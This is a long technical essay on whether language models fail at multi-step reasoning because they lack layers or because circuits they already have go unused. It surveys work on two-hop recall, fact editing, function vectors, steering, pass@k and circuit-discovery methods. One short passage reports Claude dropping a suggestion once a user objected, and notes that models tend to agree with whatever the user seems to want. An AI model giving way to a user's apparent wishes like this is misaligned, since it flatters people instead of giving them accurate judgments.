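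Some of the early answers may also be noise. In the first few layers, Patchscopes tends to produce common countries and cities, which may match the right answer by chance. Liu and colleagues tried two filters, each of which kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. The inversion on Llama 3's four-step questions remained with both, but its average size fell from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one filter and 0.8 with the other.

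Their causal test suggests the direct route matters more in weaker models. They disturbed the early-layer vectors at different positions and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing the first entity in the question, while in Llama 3 it did much less. So the step-by-step route probably accounts for much of what Llama 3 does, but it isn't the only way the model gets these questions right.

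On this view, a model fails because the wording of the two-step question doesn't bring up the second fact strongly enough in the early layers, or because attention in the later layers doesn't pick it out. Back-patching would then help by strengthening the second fact in the early layers, so its success fits this account as well as it fits a lack of layers or a weak bridge entity.

### The same layers after different training

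Editing a model's facts provides evidence that doesn't depend on reading its vectors. A model edited to treat Mathews as a citizen of the United Kingdom should answer "London" to the two-step question. Yao and colleagues tried several editing methods on this example. After one, the model answered "Moscow", and after another it answered "Birmingham".

They also compared ROME, a method that changes an early layer, with WISE, which changes later ones. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B then answered the multi-step question correctly:

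| Editing method | New fact needed in the first step | New fact needed in the second step |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layer) | 17% | 8% |
| WISE (later layers) | 50% | 67% |

Each method did better when the new fact was in the part of the network where the three-stage route would retrieve it. This supports the idea in *Hopping Too Late* that the second step may fail to retrieve a fact stored only in the early layers. However, an editing method puts a new fact in one chosen place, while a fact that appeared many times in ordinary training may be available at several layers.

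Yao and colleagues then trained models to use new facts instead of just stating them. For example, if the new fact is that Person X has become a citizen of Japan, the model might read that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and have to answer which page mentions Person X's country. In another exercise, three people wear clothes of different colours, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. The first exercise trains the model to use the new fact in a further step, and the second trains it to look up the fact after working out who is meant.

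On a test with questions of two to four steps, Llama 3 8B scored 57% after this training. It scored 28% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts and 18% after editing with ROME, even though the edited model got 87% of the separate steps right. The model had the same number of layers each time, so a lack of layers can't explain the failures that this training removed.

Zhao and colleagues improved on this in GPT-2 Large by training only the components that their analysis had linked to the multi-step question. Accuracy rose to 50%, compared with 35% for Yao and colleagues' method. Zhao and colleagues didn't need multi-step training examples, but they did use multi-step questions to decide which components to train.

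*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, which rules out memorized answers and shortcuts from earlier training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Both tasks have two steps and use the same number of layers, so depth alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that real facts appear in many contexts during training, so models learn to retrieve them at more than one point in the network.

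### Do more steps use more layers?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts found no evidence that models in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families use more depth to combine results when a question has more steps. We would expect them to if they worked through questions one step at a time and needed all their layers to do it. Layers in the second half of the network also contributed much less than those in the first. This suggests that the models have spare layers, but those layers may not contain the facts a second step would need.

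In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, a January 2026 post from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly.

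A two-step question requires one connection between facts, and a three-step question requires two. If Gemini made each connection 60% of the time, independently of the other, it would get 36% of the three-step questions right, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation gives about 10% for Opus 4, a little above its 7%. Missing facts and lucky guesses also affect the scores, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that either model suddenly runs out of layers at the third step.

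Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't publish how many layers either model has, so we can't tell whether Opus 4.5 has fewer layers or its training made it worse at combining facts in a single pass.

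## Can an ability be present and not used?

Llama 3 8B sometimes looked up a fact for one two-step question but failed to look up the same fact for another. It apparently had the circuit it needed, but the second question didn't activate it. According to the retrieval hypothesis, many other failures have the same cause. On this view, a model contains a huge number of circuits, each of them short, and it fails when the context activates the wrong ones.

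### A lookup table of circuits

In one version of the hypothesis, a language model is a giant lookup table that stores circuits instead of answers. Each circuit is shallow because it has to fit within the model's layers. Circuits can share neurons, since only a few circuits are active in any forward pass, and one circuit can use the output of another. The model has to select a circuit early enough to leave layers for running it. The selection must therefore depend on things the model can compute quickly, such as the topic and format of the prompt, so a familiar problem in an unusual format might activate the wrong circuit.

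There is some evidence that this kind of selection happens in real models. A comment on the LessWrong post *rotations in superposition* cites work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that indicate whether a model recognizes a name and control whether it recalls facts about that name. In GPT-2 Small, a single neuron in the first layer recognizes names, while the recall it controls is much more complicated.

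Sharing neurons also makes circuits less reliable. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, on the Alignment Forum, analyses an artificial network of this kind. The network's largest errors arise when signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) similarly proposes that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. An example of a rare task is "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules.

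A model that plays chess well and chmess, a chess variant, badly could fail for two reasons. It may have no circuit for the new rules, or the familiar board may activate its chess circuits instead. Describing chmess without any chess terms might show which explanation is right. If the model then played better, its chess circuits had probably been interfering.

### What later tokens can read

The lookup-table picture could also explain why models often try one strategy after another instead of following a long plan. Each forward pass outputs a single token, so the next pass would have to choose its circuits almost from scratch.

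A model can pass a choice of strategy to later positions without writing it down, because attention gives those positions access to the internal vectors at earlier ones, which hold far more information than the written tokens. If the model selects a strategy in layer 10 at one position, every later position can use that choice from layer 11 on. The choice has to go through the text only if it takes nearly all the layers to compute, and even then the model can spread it over many tokens.

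Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). Their written reasoning would work like mumbling to jog one's memory, by filling the context with words that make a good answer more likely. His lab replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text and found that performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer.

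This can't be how written steps help with every task. Irrelevant text doesn't contain the order of the cups, so it can't help a model track them through a list too long for one pass.

Kambhampati thinks Apple's puzzles exposed the limit of the step-following the models had learned. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the results came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have, but he gave no figures. The two disagree about how much reasoning models can do, but both attribute the collapse to training rather than to a fixed limit of the architecture.

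### Asking for the method first

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes several cases where models from early 2025 seemed to have the right knowledge but didn't apply it. In one, the model had to slide six named pieces on a 3×3 grid into a target pattern in as few moves as possible.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces vanish and reappear, while DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 all moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, but an online solver found a 15-move solution.

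Sotala then tried first asking Claude how to find the shortest solution to this kind of puzzle. Claude named a suitable algorithm. When Sotala gave it the same puzzle in his next message, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

The program did the searching here, so the case doesn't show that Claude could have searched for the solution in its own text. A computer can easily search the 60,480 ways to place six pieces on nine squares, but that is far too many to write out comfortably. Claude had failed to use its ability to write a search program. This looks like a failure of retrieval, provided Claude could also run code the first time. Both versions would be worth repeating a few dozen times, with an unrelated opening question of the same length as a control.

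In another case, Sotala discussed with Claude how a child of two or three thinks and behaves, then asked it to write a story about one. In a new conversation, Claude judged the child in the story to be between four and seven. When given the story back and told to make the child younger, Claude did so easily. Sotala suspects that starting a new story activates patterns common in fiction, such as unusually thoughtful children, which override the earlier discussion. However, simplifying a finished draft may just be easier than writing one.

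Claude also suggested that two federal agents with police powers should pose as health inspectors to enter a hospital, but dropped the idea when Sotala objected. This is weaker evidence because his objection contained the answer and, as he notes, models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to want.

He doesn't think any of these tasks is impossible for current models, and he expects that training on them would fix every failure he lists. He is concerned that models need such training for tasks this simple.

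### Is 9.9 greater than 9.11?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, blames a similar pattern on the architecture. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. GPT-4o brought up software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. But when Zhang asked how to compare decimals, both models explained it perfectly, and Claude even used the same two numbers as an example and got them right. Zhang gives three reasons:

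- The vector for a token blends all the contexts in which the token appears, so digits don't reliably behave like parts of a number.
- Feed-forward layers can only approximate exact operations such as arithmetic.
- Next-token prediction teaches a model to describe methods and to carry them out, but does nothing to connect the two.

The first reason is compatible with the retrieval hypothesis, because the model may have circuits for reading "9.11" as a decimal, a version number or a date, but activate the wrong one.

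The second reason can't explain this failure. Comparing two decimals is in AC0, because a Boolean circuit can check at every digit position at once whether one number has the larger digit and all earlier digits are equal. For numbers of limited length, a feed-forward network can compute the answer exactly. The third reason concerns training, so if it is correct, the problem is learnability and different training could fix it.

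Zhang's account and the retrieval hypothesis make different predictions for a model that has to answer immediately. If the architecture prevents reliable comparison, no prompt wording should help much, whereas some wording should if the model has a circuit for comparison.

A test could use thousands of random pairs of short decimals and allow only a one-word answer, to keep the number of layers and written tokens fixed. Before each question, the model would read either a sentence that presents the numbers as prices or an unrelated sentence of the same length. If accuracy were nearly perfect with the price sentence and poor with the unrelated one, the model must have had the circuit even when it answered poorly. If the price sentence made no difference, the retrieval hypothesis would look less likely, though another wording might still improve accuracy.

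The numbers should be short because errors on long ones could have another cause. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that on tasks like long arithmetic, small errors in attention add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. They predict accuracy from a basic error rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. Both quantities depend on the prompt, so better wording could help on a long sum by reducing noise instead of activating a different circuit. 9.9 and 9.11 have only five digits in total, so errors have little room to accumulate.

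### A vector in place of examples

If context selects a circuit, it may be possible to select the circuit without the context. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues did this for more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. They gave a model prompts with ten solved examples and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples to hide the task, and replaced the heads' outputs with the saved averages, one head at a time. In GPT-J, they picked the ten heads out of 448 that did most to restore the right answer.

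The sum of these ten average outputs is the "function vector" for the task. Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
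| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector for opposites also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of x, I usually", with a test word in place of x, GPT-J never produced the word's opposite without the vector, but produced it 61% of the time with the vector.

Copying a late vector back into an early layer, as in the experiments on two-step recall, gives the model extra layers to work on the same question. A function vector doesn't add layers in this way. It is an average over many prompts, so it can represent the task but not the answer for a particular word. The model still has to compute that answer in its remaining layers, and the vector has much less effect if it is added in a late layer.

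The low scores without the vector aren't really failures, because those prompts didn't specify the task. The table includes only words the model got right with ten proper examples, so the researchers already knew the ability was there. The experiment shows that selecting a task and carrying it out are separable, but not how many real failures come from poor selection.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. The vectors worked best on tasks that a model could already partly do, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. When the task was to name a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog", accuracy with the vector was 90% in a Gemma base model and 9% in a Llama base model. This fits the idea that the vectors redirect existing abilities rather than add new ones.

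### Steering a base model towards reasoning

The skills of reasoning models may already be present in the base models they come from. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers can turn it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. They can also use distillation, which trains the base model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

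*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, compares nine reasoning models with the base models they came from. The researchers sorted the sentences each reasoning model wrote into 5 to 15 categories according to the model's internal activations. The categories correspond to steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.

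The two models then worked on new problems together. If they agreed on the next token, the system wrote it. If they disagreed, it read the category from the reasoning model's activations, added the matching vector to the base model and let the base model choose the token. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of the gain recovered |
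|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39% | 55% | 59% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 76% | 88% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 63% | 70% | 97% | 18% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61% | 66% | 98% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 61% | 66% | 98% | 14% |

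Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered 76% of the gain for the four models that came from reinforcement learning alone and 11% for the other five. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the figure for distillation could also be low because their method failed to find the right vectors.

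The base model had a lot of help, because the reasoning model ran alongside it and determined when to steer it and in which direction. For the four models that came from reinforcement learning alone, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens, and Venhoff and colleagues argue that so little steering can't convey the answers. But if a solution has 1,000 tokens and steering affects 100 of them, the choices among 15 categories can carry about 390 bits, and a three-digit answer takes only 10. The reasoning model's disagreement also marks where the base model may be about to make a mistake.

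A control experiment suggests that this warning doesn't account for most of the effect. When the researchers steered at the same places with a randomly chosen category, the share of the gain recovered fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) avoids the second model. It trains a single vector that is added at one layer and finds that, for many choices of layer, this recovers a substantial part of the improvement from retraining the whole model. A vector of a few thousand numbers is unlikely to contain a new method for solving mathematical problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve them.

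Some skills are not ready to use in the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither this vector nor one from the reasoning model had that effect on the base model. The base model contained the representation but apparently lacked a circuit that turned it into backtracking. Finding a direction in a model's activations therefore doesn't establish that the model has the matching ability. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used vectors to increase or reduce backtracking in distilled reasoning models, but we can't infer from this what their base models could do.

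### What many attempts can reveal

A model may also have an ability that it uses only occasionally. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p = 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the probability that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and average it over all the problems in a benchmark.

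Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

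Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lower its success rate over many attempts if it concentrates on some solutions and loses others. Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw the same trend in one of their training runs, where single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

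They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. On programming tasks and AIME24, a set of problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, the trained models solved almost nothing that the original models couldn't. The researchers also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they were as likely as the original model's own more typical solutions. That test covered only two problems, so it can't support the broader claim that all of the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models.

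By contrast, the distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' results. However, both studies relied heavily on Qwen2.5, so their agreement may partly reflect how that model family was trained.

### Could the base models have been guessing?

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct guess is 23% in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Base models produce more varied answers than trained ones, so guessing would probably help them more.

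Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. So luck doesn't explain most of the base models' successes, but the AIME24 counts are too small to show which model can solve more problems.

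The programming results showed the same pattern. They are harder to dismiss, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests and a guess almost never does.

If a model succeeds within a few hundred attempts, that is good evidence that it has an ability, even if it rarely uses it. A model gives every token some probability, so it would produce any solution eventually, but a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 500-token solution only once in 10^2500 attempts.

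### Would longer training add new abilities?

The trained models in this study were trained fairly briefly by the standards of leading laboratories. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher once k was large enough. They leave open whether much more training would change this.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a solution that the model finds at least once. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is only 0.8%, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 34%. A curriculum that orders problems from easy to hard could therefore reach solutions that training on a fixed mixture would miss. *Curriculum Reinforcement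 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

The two sides may also disagree less than it seems. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so its pass@k score would be close to zero at any practical k. If training raised the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model would succeed 13% of the time. It would then solve a problem that had been out of reach, even though the base model could already do each step.

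## How could interpretability tell a missing circuit from an unused one?

Repeated attempts can reveal an ability only if the model sometimes uses it. If the model fails every time, researchers have to look inside it. They can read its activations, change them and trace which parts of the network affect an answer. Comparing a question the model gets right with a similar one it gets wrong could show where the computation fails.

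### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. To test whether a model has worked out by layer 12 which country a question is about, a researcher could collect that layer's vectors for thousands of questions, label each with the right country and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe also works on new questions, the vectors contain information about the country, though the model may not use it. A powerful probe might work out the country from the name of a landmark even if the model had not, so researchers usually keep probes simple.

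Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb such as "are". A researcher runs the model on these words but replaces one attention head's output with that head's output on "The key on the cabinet". If "are" becomes less likely, the model was using the head's original output to predict the verb.

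One could also set the head's output to zero, but activations are seldom zero in normal use, so accuracy might drop only because the later layers received an unusual input. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts disrupts the model less, but the average can also be unusual. The head's output on another prompt has at least occurred in a real run of the model.

### From single parts to a circuit

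Through the residual stream, every attention head and feed-forward part has a connection to every later part. GPT-2 Small has roughly ten thousand such connections and Llama 3.1 8B about a million. Patching them one at a time would take a forward pass for each. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effect of the connection from u to v ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (slope of m with respect to v's input)

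Here zᵤ is the output of part u on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the altered prompt, and m is a score for the answer, such as the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the score changes linearly between the two prompts, which is often inaccurate. Hanna and colleagues therefore measured the slope at several points between the prompts, then kept the connections with the largest estimated effects.

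The resulting circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when the signals on all other connections come from the altered prompt. The usual measure is

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the score of the whole model, m_∅ is its score on the altered prompt, and m_C is the score of the circuit alone. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.59, then F = 1.19/1.4 = 0.85, the minimum that Hanna and colleagues required. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, their circuits for choosing the right verb form contained 0.71% of all connections on average. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

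Single heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated tasks, which makes a circuit hard to interpret. Attribution graphs replace them with features that ideally stand for one concept each. Researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers with only a few features active at a time. For a given prompt, a program such as *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active feature on the others and on the output. The user can then change a feature's value and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

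Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes these graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* illustrates what they can miss. GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. An earlier study found neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year. Goodfire's graph also contained features that favour large numbers, but the feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" hardly depended on the starting year. It favoured 62 even for a war that began in 1790. In ordinary text, however, this feature consistently responds to the later years in passages full of dates. Goodfire suggests that the mismatch may arise because it measured the feature's effect on the answer separately from the other features.

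### A test on two prompts

Take again a model that can name the capital of the country where the Golden Gate Bridge stands, but not the capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of. It knows that Mathews was American, and both questions lead through the United States to Washington. A test could combine the tools as follows:

1. Check that the model answers both questions in one forward pass, that the success and the failure persist when the wording changes slightly, and that the success doesn't come from a shortcut.
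2. Find the circuit on the bridge question, with a question about the Eiffel Tower as the altered prompt. Suppose that early layers identify the country, an attention head in layer 12 carries it to the last token, and later layers look up the capital.
3. Run the Mathews question and check these parts from the bottom up. Probes can show where the country is present, and patching can show whether it affects the answer.
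4. Restore the first inactive part. If the head in layer 12 doesn't carry the country, replace its output with its output on a solved question about the United States. That question should ask about something else, such as the currency, so that the patch can't already contain "Washington".
5. Repeat the patch with other contents and in other places. The head's output for a question about Japan should produce "Tokyo". A random vector of the same length should not produce "Washington", nor should the original patch in an unrelated head of the same layer.

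The patch in step 4 stays in the same layer, so unlike back-patching, it doesn't give the model extra depth.

| Result on the failed question | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The restored part activates the later ones, the model answers correctly, and the controls behave as expected | The circuit was present but unused |
| All parts were already active, but the answer was wrong | Another circuit outweighed this one |
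| A later part doesn't work even with the right input at the right layer | That part is missing, or it needs another input that nobody restored |
| The country reaches the last token, but only at layer 21, and the same vector works at layer 12 but not at layer 21 | Too few useful layers remain after the first step |

The model looks up the capital for the bridge, so this pair of questions can't show that it lacks a way to do that. The pair could show that the model has no part that retrieves Mathews's country from this phrase, even though the model can retrieve the country when asked directly.

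The last result alone would not establish a depth limit of transformers, because the same number of layers might be enough with different weights. Establishing a limit would require proving that the task needs more steps than the model has layers.

### A circuit that is active at the wrong time

Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study when Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. When they gave it an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that respond to known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball".

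These features can also be active when the model recognizes a name but lacks the information to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. Conversely, activating the "known" features for the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

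So the model had a circuit for declining, and another circuit switched it off at the wrong time. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could have named a paper that Karpathy did write. The account is also incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

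An ordinary attribution graph of the Karpathy question would have left out the crucial "can't answer" features, because it shows only active features and these were suppressed. Comparing questions about known and unknown people revealed them, which is a good reason to test prompts in pairs.

These graphs also take the attention pattern as given. They can show that a head moved information about the country to the last token, but not why the head attended to the position that held it, or why it failed to do so on another prompt. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) proposes explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these to the graph.

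A transcoder also imitates the model less well on text unlike its training data, which is a problem when the failed prompts are unusual. In the graph for one request with scrambled spelling, almost everything for the scrambled words was unexplained error. Patching the model's own activations avoids the transcoder, but the results are harder to interpret.

### When the model never succeeds

The test needs at least one prompt that the model answers correctly. Hanna and colleagues warn that if a model cannot do a task at all, there may be no behaviour to localize. They chose tasks that their models did well and left out social reasoning partly because language models are generally poor at it.

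One remedy is to use a score that changes gradually, such as the probability of the right answer. If that probability rises from 1% to 3% when the question calls for it, a weak version of the circuit may be active even though the model still answers wrongly. But F divides by the difference between the two scores, which here is only 0.02, so a measurement error of 0.01 in the circuit's score would change F by 0.5. This makes F very uncertain when the behaviour is weak.

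Researchers can also use an easier version of the task as the solved prompt. If a model can track the cups through 16 swaps but not 32, they could find the circuit it uses for 16 and check whether it performs another round of pairing on the longer list. If the circuit already uses every layer, depth is a plausible reason for the failure. If later layers are free but don't perform another round, training probably never produced the circuit for that round.

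A third approach is to train the model briefly on the failed task, find the circuit that now does it, and look for that circuit in the original model. Hanna and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues, who found that further training mostly strengthens existing circuits. But training can also create new connections, so finding the circuit afterwards doesn't prove that it was there before. To show that it was, researchers would have to restore the inputs to the same parts of the original model and find that those parts can do the task with their original weights.

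### One task, several circuits

A part may be inactive on the failed prompt only because prompts of that form use another circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how often a circuit found on one version of a task works on another version that differs in wording, complexity or subject matter. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the other version than that version's own circuit, by more than the measurement noise.

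| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits worked on both versions in only 32% of the pairs. That figure depends heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs, and the criterion counts any drop in faithfulness larger than the noise as a failure, even a small one. But some drops were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

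The bridge question is therefore a doubtful comparison for the Mathews question, because the bridge is a landmark and Mathews is a person. A question about another player that the model answers correctly would be a better comparison. Researchers should also check several correctly answered questions of the same form. If the same part of the model is inactive on those too, its inactivity can't explain the failure.

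A highly faithful circuit may also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least matching the separate circuit for each task. Yet the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the connections in the combined circuit also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms into one circuit.

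Their remedy is to group the examples by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated different tasks perfectly. Within a task, it worked best for the seven pairs of versions with no transfer in either direction. It put the two versions in different groups for all seven pairs, and for four of them the resulting circuits clearly covered different versions. Random groups showed a boundary between versions for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

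Separating the mechanisms matters because a model can err even when a sound mechanism is active. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work on code in which models closed brackets wrongly because faulty mechanisms outweighed sound ones. Treating the mechanisms as a single circuit could hide such a conflict.

### When a worse circuit gets a better score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness from the whole distribution of possible answers, and measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts (for one task, how often its answer was correct). On four tasks in pretrained models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

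Most of these mistakes were small. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, and each test used just 100 prompts. The mistakes were larger when signals were replaced with zeros. For one search method, faithfulness then ranked the worse circuit higher in 43% of pairs, with an average difference of about 12 points. The second measure isn't a direct measure of the mechanism either, because it also replaces the signals outside the circuit.

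Geng and colleagues argue that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which it works. To test this, they took 100 pairs ranked wrongly by faithfulness on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the model's original signals. For 96 pairs, they found a combination of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. The search had up to 50 chances to succeed on each pair, so it would be useful to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking.

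In the paired test, a part could look broken only because the patch left out a supporting signal from elsewhere. Restoring more of the original signals may reveal this, but the more signals researchers restore, the less they learn about which part failed.

### Too many possible circuits

Even with a perfect score, researchers would still have to find the best circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. One version is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input. Limiting the network's depth doesn't generally make the search easy, and many versions are also hard to solve approximately.

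The proofs cover the worst case for simple feed-forward networks, a component of transformers, so trained language models may be easier to search. Still, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a circuit is missing. Finding one circuit doesn't rule out others either, since Rai and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which circuits with little overlap support the same task.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is easier to find than a minimal one. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but it may also contain unnecessary ones. If we remove a network's neurons one by one in a fixed order, the behaviour is there at the start and gone at the end, so at some point removing a single neuron must break it. We can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the search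 range. The circuit we find depends on the order of removal and may still be too large to understand.

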